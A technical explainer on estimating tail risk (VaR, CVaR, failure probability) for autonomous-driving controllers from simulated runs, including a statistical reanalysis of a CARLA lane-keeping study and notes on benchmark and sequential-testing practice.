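A car that exceeds its 2.25 m limit by 15 cm scores −0.15 whether the road beside it is empty or occupied by a cyclist. The score is the same at 20 and 50 km/h, although the car has about six times as much kinetic energy at 50. Engineers could add speed or other road users to the formula, but they would then have to compare metres with metres per second.

The margin also gives little indication of how likely a violation is. A car 1 m from the edge of its lane is more likely to cross the edge if it is heading towards it than if it is driving parallel to it. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) proposes a value for traffic rules that rises with the probability that the vehicle will comply. The accuracy of this value depends on the model that predicts the vehicle's motion.

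Some researchers judge severity using information outside the formula. *ROMAN* (2026), which tests driving systems against traffic laws written in STL, bases the severity of a violation on official penalties and on how violations occur in real traffic. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) ranks driving rules by priority and measures how badly each is violated, so violating an important rule can outweigh violating minor ones. The ranking itself needs justification, however. In the related *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), every run that obeys a rule gets a violation score of zero, so the score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a comfortable drive.

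Lindemann and colleagues use the standard robustness value with its sign reversed as a cost, so higher means worse. They let engineers convert this cost into money with any increasing function, for example one that assigns €100 to a cost of −0.25 and €50,000 to a cost of 0.15. This can make violations count for far more than near misses, but engineers have to get the amounts from another source, such as accident data. Runs with the same robustness value would still get the same amount, including the brief drift and the minute-long drift to 2.0 m.

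## Estimating tail risk from simulated drives

Each simulated drive yields one cost, which is the robustness value with its sign reversed. A risk measure turns the distribution of costs across drives into a single number that engineers can compare between controllers. Measures that focus on the worst drives reveal more about severe failures than an average does, but bounding them at a given confidence level takes more data and sometimes stronger assumptions.

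### Four risk measures on twenty drives

Suppose that controller A must keep its cross-track error within 2.25 m, so that the cost of a run is its largest error minus 2.25 m. Twenty invented runs have the following costs in metres, from best to worst:

−1.6, −1.5, −1.5, −1.4, −1.3, −1.3, −1.2, −1.2, −1.1, −1.0, −1.0, −0.9, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5

For now, we treat these costs as the whole distribution, each with a probability of 5%. Their mean is −0.9 m. Two of the costs are positive, so the failure probability is 10%.

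The value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest value such that a run's cost is at or below it with probability at least β. For β = 0.9, at least 18 of the 20 costs must be at or below the VaR, so it is the 18th-lowest cost, −0.2 m. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the average cost in the worst 1 − β share of runs. The worst tenth is the two runs with the highest costs, so the CVaR at 0.9 is their average, 0.3 m.

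If the worst share does not contain a whole number of runs, one run counts in part. A general formula covers this case:

CVaR_β(Z) = the minimum over all numbers a of  a + E[max(Z − a, 0)] / (1 − β)

Here Z is the random cost and E is the expected value. For controller A, a = −0.2 gives the minimum. The costs of the last two runs exceed −0.2 by 0.3 and 0.7, so the average excess over all 20 runs is 0.05. Dividing by 0.1 and adding −0.2 gives 0.3 again.

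Controller B also violates its specification in two of 20 runs. In each of the other 18, it stays 0.2 m closer to its path than A does. But it violates the specification by 0.1 m in one run and by 2.5 m in the other, where the car strays 4.75 m from its path.

| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.90 m | −0.98 m |
| Failure probability | 10% | 10% |
| VaR at 0.9 | −0.2 m | −0.4 m |
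| CVaR at 0.9 | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |

B has the better mean and VaR, and both controllers have the same failure probability. Only the CVaR shows that B's failures are much worse.

Published levels are easy to misread because papers define them differently. Here, β = 0.95 leaves a tail of 5%. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) uses β for the size of the tail, so the same tail has β = 0.05, and *RCSP* (2026), on robot navigation, calls the tail α. Some planners use safety margins instead of costs and average the smallest values instead of the largest.

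### Monotonicity, translation invariance and subadditivity

A risk measure R is monotone if a controller whose loss never exceeds another's, in any circumstances, never has the higher risk. The mean, VaR and CVaR are all monotone. The variance is not, since a controller that violates its limit by exactly 1 m on every run has a lower variance (zero) than one that always stays within the limit by varying margins. Lindemann and colleagues use monotonicity to show that replacing the exact margin with the robustness value, which is never larger, cannot lower the calculated risk.

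Translation invariance means that adding a constant c to every cost adds c to the risk. If engineers tighten A's limit from 2.25 m to 2 m, every cost rises by 0.25 m and the CVaR rises from 0.3 m to 0.55 m. The mean and VaR also rise by 0.25 m. The change in failure probability instead depends on how many more runs cross the new limit. Here one more run does, so the probability rises from 10% to 15%.

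A measure is subadditive if

R(Z + Z′) ≤ R(Z) + R(Z′)

for any two costs Z and Z′. The mean and CVaR have this property, but VaR in general does not. Suppose a car passes two junctions and at each, independently, has a 4% chance of causing €1,000 of damage. The VaR at 0.95 is zero for each junction, because the chance of damage is below 5%. For the whole trip, the chance of damage is 7.8%, so the VaR is €1,000. The CVaR at 0.95 is €800 for each junction and €1,032 for the trip, which is less than the sum of €1,600.

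VaR is not subadditive in general, which matters when engineers add an allowance for modelling error to a measured risk. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, for a monotone and subadditive risk measure, the risk on a second system is at most the risk on the first plus the risk of the difference between their trajectories. They apply this result to both VaR and CVaR. Their VaR bounds did exceed the risks they measured, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A guaranteed bound for VaR uses stricter levels. For example, the VaR of a sum at level 0.9 is at most the sum of the two VaRs at level 0.95, because each part exceeds its own VaR with a probability of at most 5%, so the chance that either does is at most 10%.

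### A confidence bound on VaR

Twenty real test runs would be only a sample of the distribution, so the true VaR could be higher than the 18th cost. Engineers therefore want an upper bound on the VaR that holds with confidence 1 − δ.

Let F(z) be the true probability that a run costs at most z, and let F̂(z) be the share of the N test runs that do. In 1956, Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz limited how far apart these two curves can be, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. For independent runs, the probability that the curves differ by more than ε anywhere is at most

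2 · exp(−2Nε²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

With confidence 1 − δ, F(z) is therefore at least F̂(z) − ε for every z. If z is the smallest cost for which F̂(z) is at least β + ε, then F(z) is at least β, so the VaR at level β is at most z. In practice, engineers sort the costs and read off the quantile at β + ε instead of β.

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin ε is 0.0515. For β = 0.9, the bound is the quantile at 0.9515, which is the 952nd of the 1,000 sorted costs. For β = 0.95, the bound would be the quantile at 1.0015, which does not exist, so the formula gives no finite bound. Bringing ε below 0.05 takes at least 1,060 runs, and with 1,060 runs the bound is the highest cost observed.

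Lindemann and colleagues use this margin. Cleaveland and colleagues use a wider one,

√( ln(π²N² / (3δ)) / (2N) )

which is 0.099 for the same 1,000 runs and gives a finite bound at β = 0.95 only after about 4,500. The extra width makes the bound valid for all sample sizes at once, so engineers could compute it after every run and stop whenever they liked. A campaign with a fixed number of runs gains nothing from this.

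### The exact method

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) applies a tighter bound that statisticians have known since 1945. The k-th smallest of N costs is below the VaR only if at least k runs have costs below the VaR. Each run has probability at most β of this, so the chance that the k-th smallest cost is below the VaR, making the bound wrong, is at most the chance of k or more successes in N trials with success probability β. Engineers choose the smallest k for which this chance is at most δ.

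For the worst run, k equals N and the chance that the bound fails is β^N. Since 0.95^90 is 0.0099, the worst of 90 runs bounds the VaR at level 0.95 with 99% confidence. The same rule with 95% confidence gives the 59 drives in the first section. With 1,000 runs, the previous method gave no finite bound, while the exact method gives the 966th-smallest cost.

The table shows the smallest number of runs for which each method gives a finite VaR bound, with 99% confidence.

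| Level β | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 265 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 1,060 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 26,492 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,649,159 | 4,603 |

Estimating a tail one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many runs with the first method and about ten times as many with the exact method. The first method needs more runs because its margin ε is the same at every point of the distribution, although the observed share F̂ varies much less near 0 and 1 than in the middle. With 1,000 runs, the standard deviation of F̂ is 1.6 percentage points where the true share F is 0.5 but only 0.7 where F is 0.95. For very small tails, even the exact method can take too many runs. Engineers may then use importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for the difference.

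The uniform margin's one advantage is that the bounds hold at all levels simultaneously, so engineers may choose β after seeing the costs. With the exact method, they have to fix β first.

Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots. For each measure, they estimated the true value from 10,000 runs and computed the bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 new runs. The bounds were correct at least 80% of the time, the guaranteed rate in this test. The VaR and failure-probability bounds were close to the true values, but they called the CVaR bound "somewhat loose".

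### Why CVaR is harder to bound

No number of runs can give an upper bound on CVaR without some assumption about unobserved costs. Suppose one run in 100,000 costs a million and all the others cost nothing. A campaign of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of including no million-cost run, yet such runs raise the true CVaR at 0.95 from 0 to 200. The VaR at 0.95 stays at zero because it depends only on how often costs exceed it, not on how high they go.

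The usual assumption is a ceiling b that no cost can exceed. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derive a bound from the sorted costs z₁ to z_N. With z_(N+1) set to b, and in the convention used here, it is

CVaR_β ≤ b − (1 / (1 − β)) · Σ (z_(i+1) − z_i) · max( i/N − ε − β, 0 )

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N. The margin is now ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ), slightly smaller than before because the bound is only one-sided, and δ may be at most 0.5.

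The formula assigns the maximum cost b to a share ε of all runs and fills the rest of the tail with the highest observed costs. With 1,000 runs, β = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, ε is 0.048 and the tail is 0.05, so assumed worst-case runs make up 96% of the tail. Suppose the 50 worst runs have an average cost of 0.3 m, no run has a cost above 0.5 m, and b is 5 m. The bound is then about 4.8 m, and b determines almost all of it. With 100,000 runs and the same tail average, the bound falls to about 0.75 m.

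Cleaveland and colleagues print the formula with 1/β in front of the sum and 1 − β inside the bracket, although they define CVaR with a tail of 1 − β. They probably copied the formula from Thomas and Learned-Miller, whose level is the size of the tail, without converting the level. Vincent and colleagues give a version that agrees with the formula above, and they describe it as equivalent to the 2019 bound.

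At β = 0.9, the formula as printed bounds the average of the worst 90% of runs, not the worst 10%. For controller A, it would give −0.83 m instead of 0.3 m, ignoring the sampling margin. The mistake probably affects only the printed formula, because every CVaR that Cleaveland and colleagues report for their racing car is higher than the corresponding VaR, and an average over the worst 90% of runs would normally be lower.

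The upper bound in the 2019 paper depends on the ceiling but not on the lowest possible cost. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the paper's statement that the bound does not depend on the ceiling.

Lindemann and colleagues use an older bound that depends on both. It adds

√( 5 · ln(3/δ) / (N(1 − β)) ) · (b − a)

to the CVaR of the sample, where a is now the lowest possible cost. If costs range from −2.25 to 5 m, this adds 5.5 m in the example above, so the result is higher than the ceiling itself. The older bound does have a better dependence on the tail, since it grows with 1/√(1 − β) instead of 1/(1 − β), so neither bound is always better.

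Engineers can replace the ceiling with an assumption about how quickly high costs become rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the tail falls off at least exponentially. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also allows heavier tails if the costs' moments meet a certain condition. These assumptions concern events rarer than any in the sample, so the test runs can provide little evidence for them. A ceiling is easier to justify because engineers can impose one by clipping the costs.

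### Tighter estimates

Much of the looseness comes from the uniform margin ε, not from CVaR itself. The general formula for CVaR takes a minimum over a, so inserting any fixed number for a gives an upper bound. In the example, suppose the engineers had chosen a = 0.5 m before the campaign. None of their 1,000 runs cost more than this, so with 99% confidence the probability of exceeding it is at most 0.46%. The excess is never more than 4.5 m, so the CVaR at 0.95 is at most

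0.5 + 4.5 · 0.0046 / 0.05 ≈ 0.91 m

The data, confidence and ceiling are the same as for the 4.8 m bound. But a poor choice of *a* gives a poor bound, and engineers cannot choose *a* from the same runs.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) avoids this choice by giving each sorted loss its own margin, with narrower margins in the tails, where the observed shares vary less. It uses a statistic that Robert Berk and Douglas Jones proposed in 1979 and drops the low losses that do not affect the tail. On an object-recognition task with losses between 0 and 1, its guaranteed upper bound on CVaR was 0.42, compared with 0.97 using a uniform margin and an actual value of about 0.21. The exact method still gave the best bound on a single VaR. The method was tested here on images, but it uses only the list of losses, so it would also work for losses from simulated drives.

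Newer methods for estimating averages can also help estimate CVaR, because with a fixed a the problem reduces to estimating the average excess E[max(Z − a, 0)]. *STaR-Bets* (2025) computes confidence intervals for the average of bounded quantities by simulated betting. For each candidate average, a gambler tries to multiply a starting stake by 1/δ, using bets that would not profit in expectation if the true average were at least that high. The probability of success would then be at most δ, so the method rules out the candidate if the gambler succeeds. When the number of runs is limited, *STaR-Bets* gives narrower intervals than earlier betting schemes.

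Some recent methods instead reduce the computation needed for simulation. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one distribution using samples from another that differs from it by a known amount. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses new CVaR bounds to evaluate decision rules faster when the state is only partly observable.

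A reinforcement learning algorithm can also learn the whole cost distribution and calculate CVaR from it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that the CVaR error is at most the root-mean-square error of the learned quantiles divided by √(1 − β). If the quantiles have a root-mean-square error of 5 cm, the CVaR error is at most 22 cm at β = 0.95 and 1.6 m at β = 0.999. To use this bound as a guarantee, engineers would need to know the quantile error, which they cannot measure without the true distribution.

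Several 2026 driving planners compute CVaR while the car drives, using sampled predictions of what other road users will do. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) scores each candidate path by its average predicted outcome, with deductions for poor tail outcomes and for results that vary between conditions. Numbers computed this way describe risk within the sampled predictions, not the vehicle's actual risk. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) states that its CVaR is not a safety certificate and uses conformal prediction on observed outcomes to obtain a certificate.

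### Tail measures or failure probability

For a pass-or-fail decision, VaR gives no information beyond the failure probability. The VaR at 0.95 is at or below zero exactly when at least 95% of runs meet the specification. Vincent and colleagues point out that the confidence tests for the two measures also give the same result. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, both tests pass a controller with at most 34 failures.

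VaR is useful when failures are too rare to distinguish between controllers. If two controllers each complete 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound on the failure probability is 0.46% for both. But one may have a VaR of −1 m and the other −5 cm, so a small unmodelled disturbance could make the second fail often. This is why Lindemann and colleagues measure risk on robustness values.

CVaR also accounts for how severe the outcomes in the tail are. Cleaveland and colleagues simulated six networks for the F1/10 racing car, with 50,000 runs for each network and LiDAR model. When random LiDAR rays failed, controller 4 had the lowest VaR at 0.9 but the third-lowest CVaR. With a LiDAR model learned from real scans, it came fourth on both measures, while the two controllers with the lowest CVaR in the first test were again the best two. This is only one comparison of six networks, but CVaR predicted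 the later ranking better than VaR did.

However, the result depends on β. Controller B looks safer than A at β = 0, where CVaR equals the mean, but A looks safer at β = 0.9. The costs don't determine which level is right, so engineers who choose β after seeing the results can influence which controller looks safer. They can instead fix β in advance or report the whole curve of CVaR against β, though the curve may not identify a single safer controller.

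CVaR can also hide how often a controller fails. At β = 0.8, A's CVaR is exactly zero, because the margins of 0.4 m and 0.2 m in two compliant runs cancel the violations of 0.1 m and 0.5 m. Lowering CVaR does not always make violations less likely, although *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) argues that minimising it reduces both their probability and their severity. If A's three worst runs each had a violation of 0.1 m, its CVaR at β = 0.9 would fall from 0.3 m to 0.1 m, but its failure probability would rise from 10% to 15%. However, a CVaR at or below zero guarantees a failure probability of at most 1 − β.

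Clipping weakens the case for CVaR further. Lindemann and colleagues consider clipping harmless in most applications, because a run beyond the lower cutoff is clearly safe and one beyond the upper cutoff has already failed. But CVaR is supposed to distinguish between failures. If engineers clip costs at 0.5 m, B's 2.5 m violation counts as 0.5 m, and both controllers have a CVaR of 0.3 m. Raising the upper cutoff preserves the difference but loosens the bound.

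Failure probability is also easier to explain. In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) state their results for a simulated driving system in this form, for example that it avoids a collision with a probability of at least 99%, with 99.9% confidence. They still use the margin to get these results. They train a small network to predict the smallest distance between vehicles from a scenario's settings, measure its largest error λ on sampled runs, and then try to prove that the predicted distance minus λ is always large enough. By their formula, estimating λ takes 1,582 runs, whereas 688 collision-free runs would support the same statement directly, but the network also helps to locate the settings in which the system is unsafe.

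Failure probability is the better basis for a safety claim because it needs no ceiling, takes fewer runs to estimate and is easy to interpret. CVaR is more useful for choosing between controllers that fail about equally often, provided engineers set β and the ceiling before they see the results.

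## Comparing four lane-keeping controllers by risk

Lindemann and colleagues used risk measures to choose between four neural network controllers that steer a car through the same double left turn in CARLA. No controller was best on every specification. A controller that imitates an expert was safer at the start of the drive, and one built on a control barrier function was safer afterwards. Some of these differences are far too large to be due to chance, but 1,000 runs per controller are too few to settle others.

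### The four controllers

A conventional controller kept the car at 20 km/h, so the networks only had to steer. All four learned from recordings of CARLA's built-in steering controller.

Two of the networks imitate the expert's commands, and each has one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The full-state version receives the cross-track error, the orientation error, the speed, the internal state of the speed controller and the rate at which the path turns. The partial-state version does not receive the speed or the speed controller's state.

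The other two controllers each use a control barrier function, h, to generate steering commands. This function must meet the same condition as the barrier certificates described earlier, which are used to check finished controllers. At each step, the controller picks the smallest steering command that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −k · h.

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, showed how to learn h from recordings of safe driving. They model the steering by

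de/dt = s · sin θ

dθ/dt = (s / 2.51) · tan σ − r

where e is the cross-track error, θ the orientation error, s the speed, σ the steering angle and r the rate at which the path turns. The distance between the axles is 2.51 m.

The expert drove safely, so the recordings contain no unsafe states to learn from. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues therefore labelled the 40% of recorded states at the edge of the data as unsafe. They trained h, a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, to be negative at those states and positive at the others. They also trained it to satisfy the condition above under the expert's commands. They prove that the resulting controller is safe if the recorded states are dense enough, h changes slowly enough between them and the model's error bounds are correct. However, their training penalises violations of the constraints but does not rule them out, so a trained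 network may lack this guarantee. One run of their full-state controller ended in a collision on a course not used in training.

One of the two barrier controllers receives the full state. The other estimates the cross-track error from dashboard camera images and receives the exact values of the other state variables.

### Results of the 4,000 runs

Each run began at a random position up to 1 m from the path, with the car pointing up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) away from it. Lindemann and colleagues also added random noise of up to 0.1 radians to the steering commands. They ran each controller 1,000 times and checked five specifications, including the lane limit, recovery and heading requirements described earlier:

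- Lane limit, whole drive: the cross-track error never exceeds 2.25 m.
- Lane limit, after 10 s: the same limit, ignoring the first ten seconds.
- Settling: within five seconds, the error falls below 1.25 m and stays there for five seconds.
- Recovery: after the first ten seconds, the car returns promptly from any excursion beyond 1.25 m.
- Heading: whenever the car is more than 1.25 m to one side, it soon stops pointing away from the path.

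The controllers met them in the following shares of runs.

| Specification | Imitation, full state | Barrier, full state | Imitation, partial state | Barrier, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane limit, whole drive | 97.5% | 86.3% | 0.5% | 36.4% |
| Lane limit, after 10 s | 97.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 37.7% |
| Settling | 100% | 99.8% | 42.0% | 83.0% |
| Recovery | 70.3% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Heading | 100% | 100% | 24.7% | 50.3% |

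Both controllers with less information did much worse. The partial-state imitation controller almost always failed, which is surprising because it lacked only speed-related information. Each type had only one trained network, so the results cannot show whether the missing inputs or an unlucky training run caused the poor performance.

The reported upper bounds on risk for the two full-state controllers are listed below. They are in metres, except for the heading specification, which mixes metres and radians. Lower values are better.

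| Specification | VaR at 0.85: imitation | VaR at 0.85: barrier | VaR at 0.95: imitation | VaR at 0.95: barrier | Mean: imitation | Mean: barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane limit, whole drive | −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 1.13 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Lane limit, after 10 s | −0.17 | −0.94 | 0.46 | −0.79 | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| Settling | −0.58 | −0.16 | −0.32 | 0.06 | −0.65 | −0.30 |
| Recovery | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
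| Heading | −0.58 | −0.47 | −0.13 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.55 |

### Why the ranking reverses

The full-state barrier controller exceeded the lane limit in 137 runs, always within the first ten seconds. The full-state imitation controller exceeded it in 25 runs, always after the first ten seconds.

The early failures come from the starting positions. At 20 km/h, a car pointing 0.4 radians away from its path moves sideways at 2.2 m/s. From 1 m off the path, it would reach the 2.25 m limit in about 0.6 seconds unless the controller steered back. The barrier controller always picks the smallest command that suffices, which may explain why its early errors were larger. These errors were brief, since the controller met the settling specification in all but two runs.

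Which controller is better therefore depends on how often a real car would be so badly placed. Lindemann and colleagues chose the range of starting positions, and a narrower range would probably have reduced the barrier controller's failures. For a car already following its lane, the results after ten seconds are more relevant, and they favour the barrier controller.

On recovery, the barrier and imitation controllers have almost the same mean cost (about −0.05 m after subtracting the statistical margin of 0.18 m from the bounds), but their success rates differ by 27 percentage points. The barrier controller's largest error after the first ten seconds averages 1.26 m, almost exactly the distance at which the recovery specification starts to apply, so most of its runs pass by a few centimetres. The imitation controller's largest error averages 1.82 m. It passes some runs by a wider margin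 but fails 30% of all its runs, two thirds of those by less than 9 cm.

The success rates on recovery are very sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 1.25 m to 1.34 m would increase the imitation controller's success rate from 70% to about 90%. Lowering it to 1.23 m would reduce the barrier controller's success rate from 97% to 90% or less.

### Whether one controller is "least risky"

Lindemann and colleagues conclude that the full-state imitation controller is the better choice for the lane limit over the whole drive. For this specification, they also report lower bounds, which combine with the upper bounds to form 99% confidence intervals.

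| Risk measure | Imitation, full state (m) | Barrier, full state (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.61 to −0.25 | −0.74 to −0.38 |
| VaR at 0.85 | −0.26 to −0.17 | −0.13 to 0.14 |
| VaR at 0.95 | −0.17 to 0.46 | 0.11 to 1.13 |
| CVaR at 0.85 | −2.35 to 1.44 | −1.97 to 1.82 |

Two 99% intervals are both correct with probability at least 98%. The intervals for VaR at 0.85 do not overlap, which is good evidence that the imitation controller is less risky by that measure.

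The controllers may differ in VaR at 0.95 even though their intervals overlap. For two independent estimates with the same standard error, separate 99% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 5.2 standard errors apart, but a 99% interval for the difference excludes zero when they are 3.6 standard errors apart. Comparing separate intervals therefore misses some differences that a direct test would find.

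The failure counts show that the imitation controller is less risky than the barrier controller at this level too. If a controller fails in at most 34 of 1,000 runs, the exact method from the previous section gives 99% confidence that its VaR at 0.95 is at or below zero. The imitation controller failed in 25 runs. The barrier controller failed in 137, so its VaR at 0.95 is almost certainly positive. The overlap results from the wide statistical margin.

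The published upper bounds at 0.95 need careful reading. With 1,000 runs, the formula Lindemann and colleagues use gives no finite bound at this level, yet they report one. On the settling specification, the barrier controller's bound is positive although only two of its runs had a positive cost, so the bound must come from one of those two. The reported bounds are probably the highest costs observed. These are valid upper bounds, but each depends on a single run. That weakens the result on heading, where the imitation controller has the lower VaR at 0.85 and the barrier controller has the lower bound at 0.95.

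The CVaR intervals are too wide to give any information about the ranking. Lindemann and colleagues clipped the costs to between −2.25 and 1.25 m, and both intervals are wider than that range. The sample CVaRs are −0.09 m for the imitation controller and 0.29 m for the barrier controller. The tighter bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller would reduce the imitation controller's upper limit from 1.44 m to about 0.4 m, which is still too high to separate the two controllers.

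### Many comparisons on the same data

Four controllers and five specifications make 20 cost distributions. If each set of VaR bounds is correct with 99% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all 20 are correct is only 80%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of statements. With δ = 0.01/20 = 0.0005, the margin becomes

√( ln(2 / 0.0005) / 2000 ) ≈ 0.064

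instead of 0.051. The upper bound on the VaR at 0.85 is then the 915th-smallest cost instead of the 902nd. No further correction is necessary for reporting several VaR levels, because this margin holds at all levels simultaneously. Bounds on the mean and CVaR would need their own share of δ.

For the lane limit over the whole drive, the two intervals for VaR at 0.85 are only 4 cm apart, and the published numbers are not enough to tell whether they would still be separate with the wider margin. The difference in success rates would certainly remain clear. It is 11.2 percentage points, or more than nine standard errors, and even a correction for all 30 comparisons between pairs of controllers requires fewer than four standard errors. The differences in the lane limit after ten seconds and in recovery are also clear. The difference in settling, two failures against none, could easily be chance.

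A correction for 20 distributions does not cover specifications that the researchers chose after seeing the data. Lindemann and colleagues saw that the barrier controller had a long tail over the whole drive and guessed that the start of the drive caused it. They then tested this guess on the same 1,000 runs by separating out the first ten seconds. They also stopped reporting CVaR once its bounds proved too wide. The guess was right, because 137 failures against none is too large a difference to be chance. But a cut-off chosen after looking at the runs can make the later part of the drive look better than it is. Simulated runs are easy to produce, so engineers can explore one set and confirm the result on a new one.

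### Paired runs

Part of the variation between runs comes from the starting position and the noise. If engineers run two controllers with the same random seeds, and therefore the same starts and noise, they can compute the difference in cost for each pair of runs. When the two costs have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing reduces the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, 200 pairs are as informative as 1,000 independent runs of each controller. The separate intervals in the CARLA study do not use pairing.

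*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) compares driving controllers on 150 paired scenarios in a deterministic simulator, so the controller is the only configured difference within each pair. For one comparison, it reports a confidence interval for each group's mean. An interval for the mean paired difference would usually be narrower.

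The same seed does not always reproduce the same drive. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated a hard-braking scenario in CARLA three times with each of two drivers. The rule-based driver's speeds were identical in all three runs, but those of the driver trained by reinforcement learning differed substantially. Pairing is still valid in such cases, but it helps less.

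### One turn and all other driving

The CARLA study ran each controller 1,000 times, but only on the stretch of road where the training data was collected. More runs would make the estimates for that turn more precise but would add no evidence about a right turn or a motorway. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that results carry over even between similar situations. Most of the eight autopilots in that study lacked what the researchers call determinacy, the property that a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from any state along the way.

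Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, has much broader coverage. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes it as 220 short CARLA routes covering 44 types of scenario, with five routes per type. Five routes are too few to rank controllers on any one type. Even over all 220 routes, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points, if route outcomes are independent.

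Scoring details can affect results more than chance does. The same work reports that the model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under one set of Bench2Drive rules and 73.9 under another that treats slow driving differently. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's comfort metric mostly measures how long a vehicle stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. After correcting the metric and comparing models at matched speeds, the paper no longer detected the apparent trade-off between comfort and driving score.

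*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) compares the usual driving score with decision accuracy, which measures whether an agent correctly decides to stop or continue. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving agent, 0.26. TF++ had the lowest driving score, yet its decision accuracy was 0.49. The researchers ran each test under several seeds and computed bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. If no observed run failed, a bootstrap interval for the failure probability contains only zero, which is the same flaw the normal approximation has.

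Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a more careful design in *When the Score Becomes the Target* to test whether reinforcement learning and other optimisation improve driving planners, which output a path for the car to follow. They evaluated each planner before and after optimisation on the same 288 scenes and computed paired bootstrap intervals. They also corrected for multiple tests with Holm's method, which compares the smallest of m p-values with δ/m, the next with δ/(m − 1) and so on. This method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction but can detect more differences.

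Optimisation improved three of the five planners when a simulated tracking controller followed their paths, but made the same three worse when the simulator moved the car exactly along them. Qwen-Drive, for example, gained 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first case and lost 0.388 in the second, where the number of runs that left the road rose from 26 to 111. The intervals excluded zero in both cases, so both results are statistically significant, but neither supports a general claim that the optimised planner drives better.

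### Showing that two controllers are equivalent

*FAST* (2026), which speeds up reinforcement learning for driving, compares policies on 14 metrics and treats them as statistically equivalent if the 95% interval for the mean difference contains zero. This is weak evidence of equivalence because an interval from very few runs nearly always contains zero. To show equivalence, engineers should choose the largest difference they would tolerate and check that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

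*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) illustrates the difference between the two rules with a example that assumes 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, and a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.9 to 0.6 points. It contains zero but extends beyond the tolerance, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. The same calculation applies to two controllers. In the CARLA study, the settling results support equivalence within one percentage point of failure probability, although the VaR bounds suggest that the imitation controller passes by a wider margin.

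### Stopping early

Engineers often look at the results partway through and add runs if the answer is unclear. With an ordinary test, this makes a false finding more likely. If engineers test two equally good controllers at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of a false finding at some point is about 19%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for success-or-failure results that avoids this problem. Engineers can stop after any trial, up to a maximum fixed in advance, and STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

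Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to any score between 0 and 1 with a test called N-SCORE. It starts with a stake of X = 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

X_new = X · (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old controllers, and ξ is a bet between 0 and 1 that the test sets before each trial. The test declares the new controller better once X reaches 1/α. By the same reasoning as for the betting intervals in the previous section, the probability of doing so wrongly is at most α. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that such guarantees hold no matter how often researchers check the data or when they stop.

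For α = 1%, the stake must reach 100. If the true success rates equal those in the CARLA study and ξ is always 0.5, the test would need far fewer than 1,000 runs of each controller. It would take about 45 runs of each to show that the barrier controller is better at recovery, and about 120 to show that the imitation controller is better at keeping to the lane limit over the whole drive.

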